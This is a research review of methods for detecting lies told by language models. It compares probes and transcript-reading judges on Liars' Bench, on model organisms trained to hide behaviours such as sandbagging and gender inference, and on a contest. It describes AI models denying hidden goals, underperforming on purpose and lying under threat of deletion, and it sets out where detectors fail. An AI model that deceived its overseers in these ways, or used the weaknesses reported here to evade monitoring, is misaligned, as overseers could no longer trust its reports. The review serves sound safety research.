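If the direction a probe reads means different things in different contexts, the probe should work on some kinds of lies and fail or give reversed scores on others. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for such differences by testing the same detectors on many kinds of lies. Mixed results alone do not show that the representation depends on context, because they can also come from wrong labels, narrow training data, or models that represent their own false statements as true.

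### Lies with different motives

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published the benchmark Liars' Bench in November 2025. It contains lies and honest replies from four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when nothing pushes it to lie.

The settings differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. In one, the prompt asks for a false answer. Another uses models trained to do badly on yes/no questions when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase. According to Cooney and colleagues, standard deception probes and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions both performed close to chance in many settings. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that detectors had particular trouble when the transcript alone did not reveal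 the lie.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* gives detailed results for four more settings. The AUROCs below are for Mistral Small 3.1, two thirds of the way through the model:

| Setting | The lie | Logistic regression | Quadratic probe | Follow-up probe | Probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model claims to be human, for example, because the prompt tells it to convince the user | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
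| Gender secret | A model trained to assume the user's gender denies knowing it | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer when the right one could help someone do harm | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The first three probes were trained on other data, including 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications. The quadratic probe also uses products of pairs of entries in the activation. The follow-up probe reads the activation after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prefilled "No". The probe in the last column reads activations from the same position, but it was trained on half of the setting's own examples and tested on the other half.

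The last column shows that the activations contain information that separates lies from honest replies, so missing information cannot explain the failures. A reversed ranking between two datasets does not establish the paper's conclusion that a model's representation of denying dangerous knowledge is the inverse of its representation of fabrication. A denial of dangerous knowledge resembles a refusal, which is usually honest, so a probe that had partly learned to associate a cautious tone with honesty would also rank these lies as honest. A probe trained on both kinds of lies could test this, but the paper does not include one.

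Other results suggest that the training data matter. Training on omissions gave better results on knowledge reports than training on any other kind of lie at both layers tested, perhaps because denying knowledge also withholds information. In Gemma-2-27B, logistic regression scored 0.35 on these reports, a much weaker reversal. The layer also matters, since in Mistral the same method scored 0.64 on harm-pressure choice a fifth of the way through the model but 0.31 at the later layer.

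A quadratic probe can compute the exclusive-or of two features, so it could learn to correct for an interaction between truth and context, but only if the context varies in its training data. The quadratic probe's poor results are therefore not evidence against an interaction.

### How far wrong labels can lower a score

Cooney and colleagues checked the labels for harm-pressure choice, which come from a set of questions about biological and cyber weapons. They asked a model without the usual safety training whether it agreed with the answer marked as correct. It disagreed in 34% of the cases where Llama-3.3-70B's reply was labelled a lie and 13% of those where the reply was labelled honest.

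The effect of random label errors is easy to calculate. Suppose a share *p* of the labelled lies are really honest, and a share *q* of the labelled honest replies are really lies. A perfect detector ranks a pair correctly if both labels are right, does no better than chance if one is wrong, and ranks the pair backwards if both are wrong. Its measured AUROC is therefore

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) + ½[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] = 1 − (*p* + *q*)/2

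If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would score 1 − (0.34 + 0.13)/2, or about 0.77. Wrong labels could therefore explain why even probes trained on harm-pressure choice do worse than probes trained on the other settings. They cannot explain a perfect detector scoring 0.31, because that would require *p* + *q* to be greater than 1. Errors that depend on something the probe detects could lower the score more than random errors.

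Some labels also depend on the definition of a lie. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, quotes a reply from Liars' Bench in which the model states that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer, and then writes that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as a lie, although it would mislead nobody.

### Detectors that read the whole transcript

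*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research fellowship, tested whether detectors would transfer better if trained on lies that models had produced themselves. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

Most of the settings put the model under pressure without telling it to lie. In one, a chess program is told that its developers will delete it if its rating exceeds 1,200, then chooses a bad move and defends it. In another, earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. It then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies it without mentioning the star. In other settings, the model plays a public relations role, denies having certain abilities, or agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. In a multi-turn debate, however, the system prompt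 tells the model to lie.

The researchers asked each question neutrally, then under pressure, and looked for contradictions. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information about how each arose, which changed about 25% of the labels. Many apparent cases of sycophancy turned out to be random changes of answer. When models judged their own earlier statements, 46% of the labels were unstable. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 60 to 100% of cases, depending on the category, but this check covered only ten cases in most categories.

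The detectors in this study were language models that read the transcript and judged whether it contained a lie:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 0.98–0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted | 0.46–0.80, depending on the lie and the prompt |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned, on the kinds of lies it was trained on | 0.95, up from 0.60 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned, on other kinds of lies | 0.70–0.75 |

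The researchers trained each fine-tuned detector on about 5,000 examples covering half the kinds of lies and tested it on the other kinds. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not improve transfer. Training on one kind of sycophancy helped with others, and training on denials of the ability to draw with text characters helped with the chess lies. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other lies almost never detected deliberate underperformance.

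Fine-tuning can change how the model combines information at every layer, so these detectors were not limited to one direction. Context-dependent directions therefore can't be the whole explanation for poor transfer. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned the surface features of each setting. The score of 0.95 also limits random label errors to a *p* + *q* of at most 0.1, by the formula above. Any larger errors must have been regular enough for the detector to learn.

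They also suggest that some of the models were not lying. A model that chose an answer because of a star may not know why it did, so its false explanation could be a sincere guess. A model playing a press officer may have adopted different beliefs. The same training label would then cover lies, guesses and changes of role, and no single feature would match all three.

Prompted models did better when asked about another AI than about themselves. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that asking about another AI lets a model answer without breaking character. Qwen3-235B's near-perfect scores show that the transcripts contained enough evidence to reproduce most of the labels. But the labels came from another language model, so some of the agreement may reflect similar judgement between the two models rather than access to what the original model believed.

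### Prompted and trained-in lies

Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a prompt asks for with lies that come from training. For the first kind, they gave 31 models, with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, prompts that encouraged honesty or lying about trivia. All four of their detectors worked better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies not flagged, so 0.5 is guessing.)

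The trained-in lies come from 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a flaw so researchers can study it. These were made by training two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to show seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, assuming the user is a woman, or answering maths questions wrongly in English. Each model denies its behaviour when asked.

The models' written reasoning is evidence that these denials are lies. One model reasons that it knows the user is female but should deny this, and then denies it. The researchers discarded replies without such reasoning. They had trained the models on this kind of reasoning, so they also tested whether the belief about the user's gender affected other tasks. When asked to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery, the model used feminine forms for the speaker. In such tests, the Qwen 3.5 models acted on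 the trained gender 60% of the time and the Qwen 3.6 models 78%. A comparable model from Liars' Bench did so 49% of the time.

The detectors did much worse on the trained models. These are medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
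| Classifier using 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning as well as the reply, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. This score overstates its advantage, because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The instruction-pair probe, based on the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, still has an AUROC of 0.75, but its threshold was set on ordinary instructions and no longer separates lies from honest replies.

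To separate the effect of training from that of the behaviour, Cooney and colleagues put the instructions to know and deny the user's gender in a prompt instead of training the model to follow them. The instruction-pair probe's AUROC was only 0.68, so it is weak even when the lie is not trained in. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.90 to 0.93, and they attribute its lower scores on the trained models to fine-tuning. Another possibility is that the probe partly detected the instruction to deny, which is in the activations when it is in the prompt but may not be after training.

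A model may also fail to recognise its own behaviour. In 17.5 to 20% of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B, the base for many earlier model organisms, admitted to four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to show. The two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of answers. If the original Llama is wrong about itself this often, it is hard to tell whether a version trained to hide something knows what it is hiding.

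### What a text reader can infer

EleutherAI entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026 in which 19 teams submitted detectors. The contest used three model families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters, and two hidden validation sets called Iris and Notus. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three families:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' mean probe | 0.475–0.950 | 0.464–0.617 |
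| Organisers' follow-up probe | 0.479–0.989 | 0.480–0.583 |
| Organisers' "Did you lie?" probe | 0.338–0.854 | 0.495–0.705 |
| Organisers' text-reading judge | 0.949–0.970 | 0.526–0.611 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.956–0.976 | 0.859–0.923 |
| EleutherAI, with access to the model's internals | 0.983–0.992 | 0.871–0.932 |

EleutherAI's text-only detector used a smaller language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then listed the reply's factual claims and decided whether any was false or misleading. The version with internal access also prompted the suspect model to judge its own conversation as though another AI had produced it. This version used an activation probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no claims to check.

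This method works well for false statements about the world, but it doesn't necessarily detect what the suspect model believes. EleutherAI demonstrated this with 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B replied that it didn't know the answer. In half of them, Gemma had answered the question correctly five times out of five when asked normally, and in the other half it had failed every time. The replies were the same in both groups, but three judges separated the groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Qwen 3.5 9B's own ability to answer the question predicted Gemma's knowledge even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from similar texts, so a judge can use its own knowledge to guess what another model knows. An activation detector should therefore outperform such a judge before researchers conclude that the detector is detecting beliefs.

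After the contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each probe worked very well on some datasets and gave significantly reversed results on at least one. EleutherAI interprets this to mean that the probes detect real signals whose role changes between contexts. Narrow training data would explain the results equally well. The probes were mostly trained on the contest's development data, and EleutherAI classifies the lies in 21 of the 23 development datasets as terse and factual, such as a claim that hydrogen has atomic number 2.

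### Fixed directions and detectors that use more context

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of detectors. It compares four kinds of probes trained on the same 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Many transcripts contain an honest or dishonest reply, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an answer of "Yes" or "No", in all four combinations. "Yes" is a lie after a dishonest reply and "No" is a lie after an honest one, so the final answer's label is the exclusive-or of the first reply's honesty and the final word. A linear probe can detect these lies only if the model has already combined the two.

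The simplest detector averages linear probes that read the same token at several layers. A second replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The other two use activations from six layers and every token of the final exchange. One of them, the axial probe, is a small transformer. The other also uses the covariance of the activations, which describes how they vary together across the tokens.

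At test time, Hollinsworth and colleagues often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtract the probe's score for "No" from its score for "Yes". This difference, like the margin that Lampinen and colleagues used, cancels any constant the context adds to both scores, but it can't correct a reversed direction.

They tested the probes on seven versions of Qwen 3.6 27B, each trained to have a different one of the hidden behaviours from Cooney and colleagues, and on an eighth model of their own. They also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text. The table combines these results with the earlier ones. The first row gives averages over the four Liars' Bench settings for Mistral, and the next three give medians over models.

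| Test | Linear probe | AUROC | Detector using more context | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liars' Bench | one layer | 0.46 | quadratic probe | 0.39 |
| | | | follow-up probe | 0.35 |
| Lies of trained models (Cooney and colleagues) | instruction pairs | 0.75 | "Did you lie?" probe | 0.75 |
| Hidden-goal denials, no added question | one layer, four deeper layers tested | 0.74–0.86 | axial probe | 0.94 |
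| Hidden-goal denials, with an added question | several layers | 0.90 | axial probe | 0.91 |
| | | | covariance probe | 0.90 |
| | | | activation oracle | 0.94 |
| Hidden side tasks by Kimi K3 | several layers | 0.89 | axial and covariance probes | 0.98 |

More context did not improve ranking in the first two tests, where the detectors were trained on narrower data. Gains were clearest with the larger training set. On hidden-goal denials, the "Did you lie?" probe, which reads the model's answer to that question, had a median of 0.75. With no question added, the best single-layer linear probe trained on the new data reached 0.86, and the axial probe reached 0.94. The probe's architecture therefore accounts for about half of the improvement, and differences in data and method for the rest.

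With an added question, linear probes did almost as well as the more complex ones, plausibly because the question makes the model itself combine the relevant information before the probe reads the activation. The covariance and axial probes did better on Kimi K3, a much larger model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested false answers about Chinese politics on this model, and all four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on these answers. However, at a threshold set on the training data, the two probes that read many tokens flagged every lie, while the linear probe flagged 17%. None of the probes flagged an honest answer.

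The oracle's results varied widely between behaviours. It beat the axial probe by 0.19 and 0.15 on the two models that conceal the user's gender, but scored 0.06 lower on the one that secretly flatters certain users. The oracle reads all 64 layers and every token of the conversation, so its advantage may come from having more information. Simply comparing the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" had a median score of 0.91. When the threshold allowed at most 2% false alarms, the oracle, the axial probe and the model's own answer each caught a median of only about 40% of lies.

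The eighth model secretly recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but not to free users, so the same denial is a lie only when made to business customers. One line of the system prompt states which kind of user the model is talking to. The axial probe separated denials of this goal from denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 for business customers and 0.745 for free users. At the same threshold, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the true ones, so it responds to more than the wording of the denial. But an AUROC of 0.745 where there is no lie suggests that the subject of the question also affects the probe.

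The model that fails maths questions on purpose was the hardest to classify, with an AUROC of 0.63 for the axial probe and 0.80 for the oracle. When the conversation already included an example of the model giving a wrong answer, the axial probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the model may not have believed it had a hidden goal until it saw the example. But the example also puts evidence of the behaviour in the text, so the rise doesn't show whether the model's belief changed or the lie became easier to detect.

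Goyal and colleagues tested probes on kinds of lies left out of training, using data from Liars' Bench. They found that larger probes still helped, but access to more layers did not always help. This is the closest available test of whether using more of the activations improves transfer on that benchmark.

Several direct comparisons are missing. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the oracle only on the hidden-goal models because it is resource-intensive to run. Hopkins and colleagues tested no activation probes, so it is unknown whether a probe would transfer better than a fine-tuned model on their 12 settings. Von Klinski and colleagues compared linear probes in their persona tests, so it is also unknown whether the axial probe would remain reliable when a character's beliefs conflict with the assistant's.
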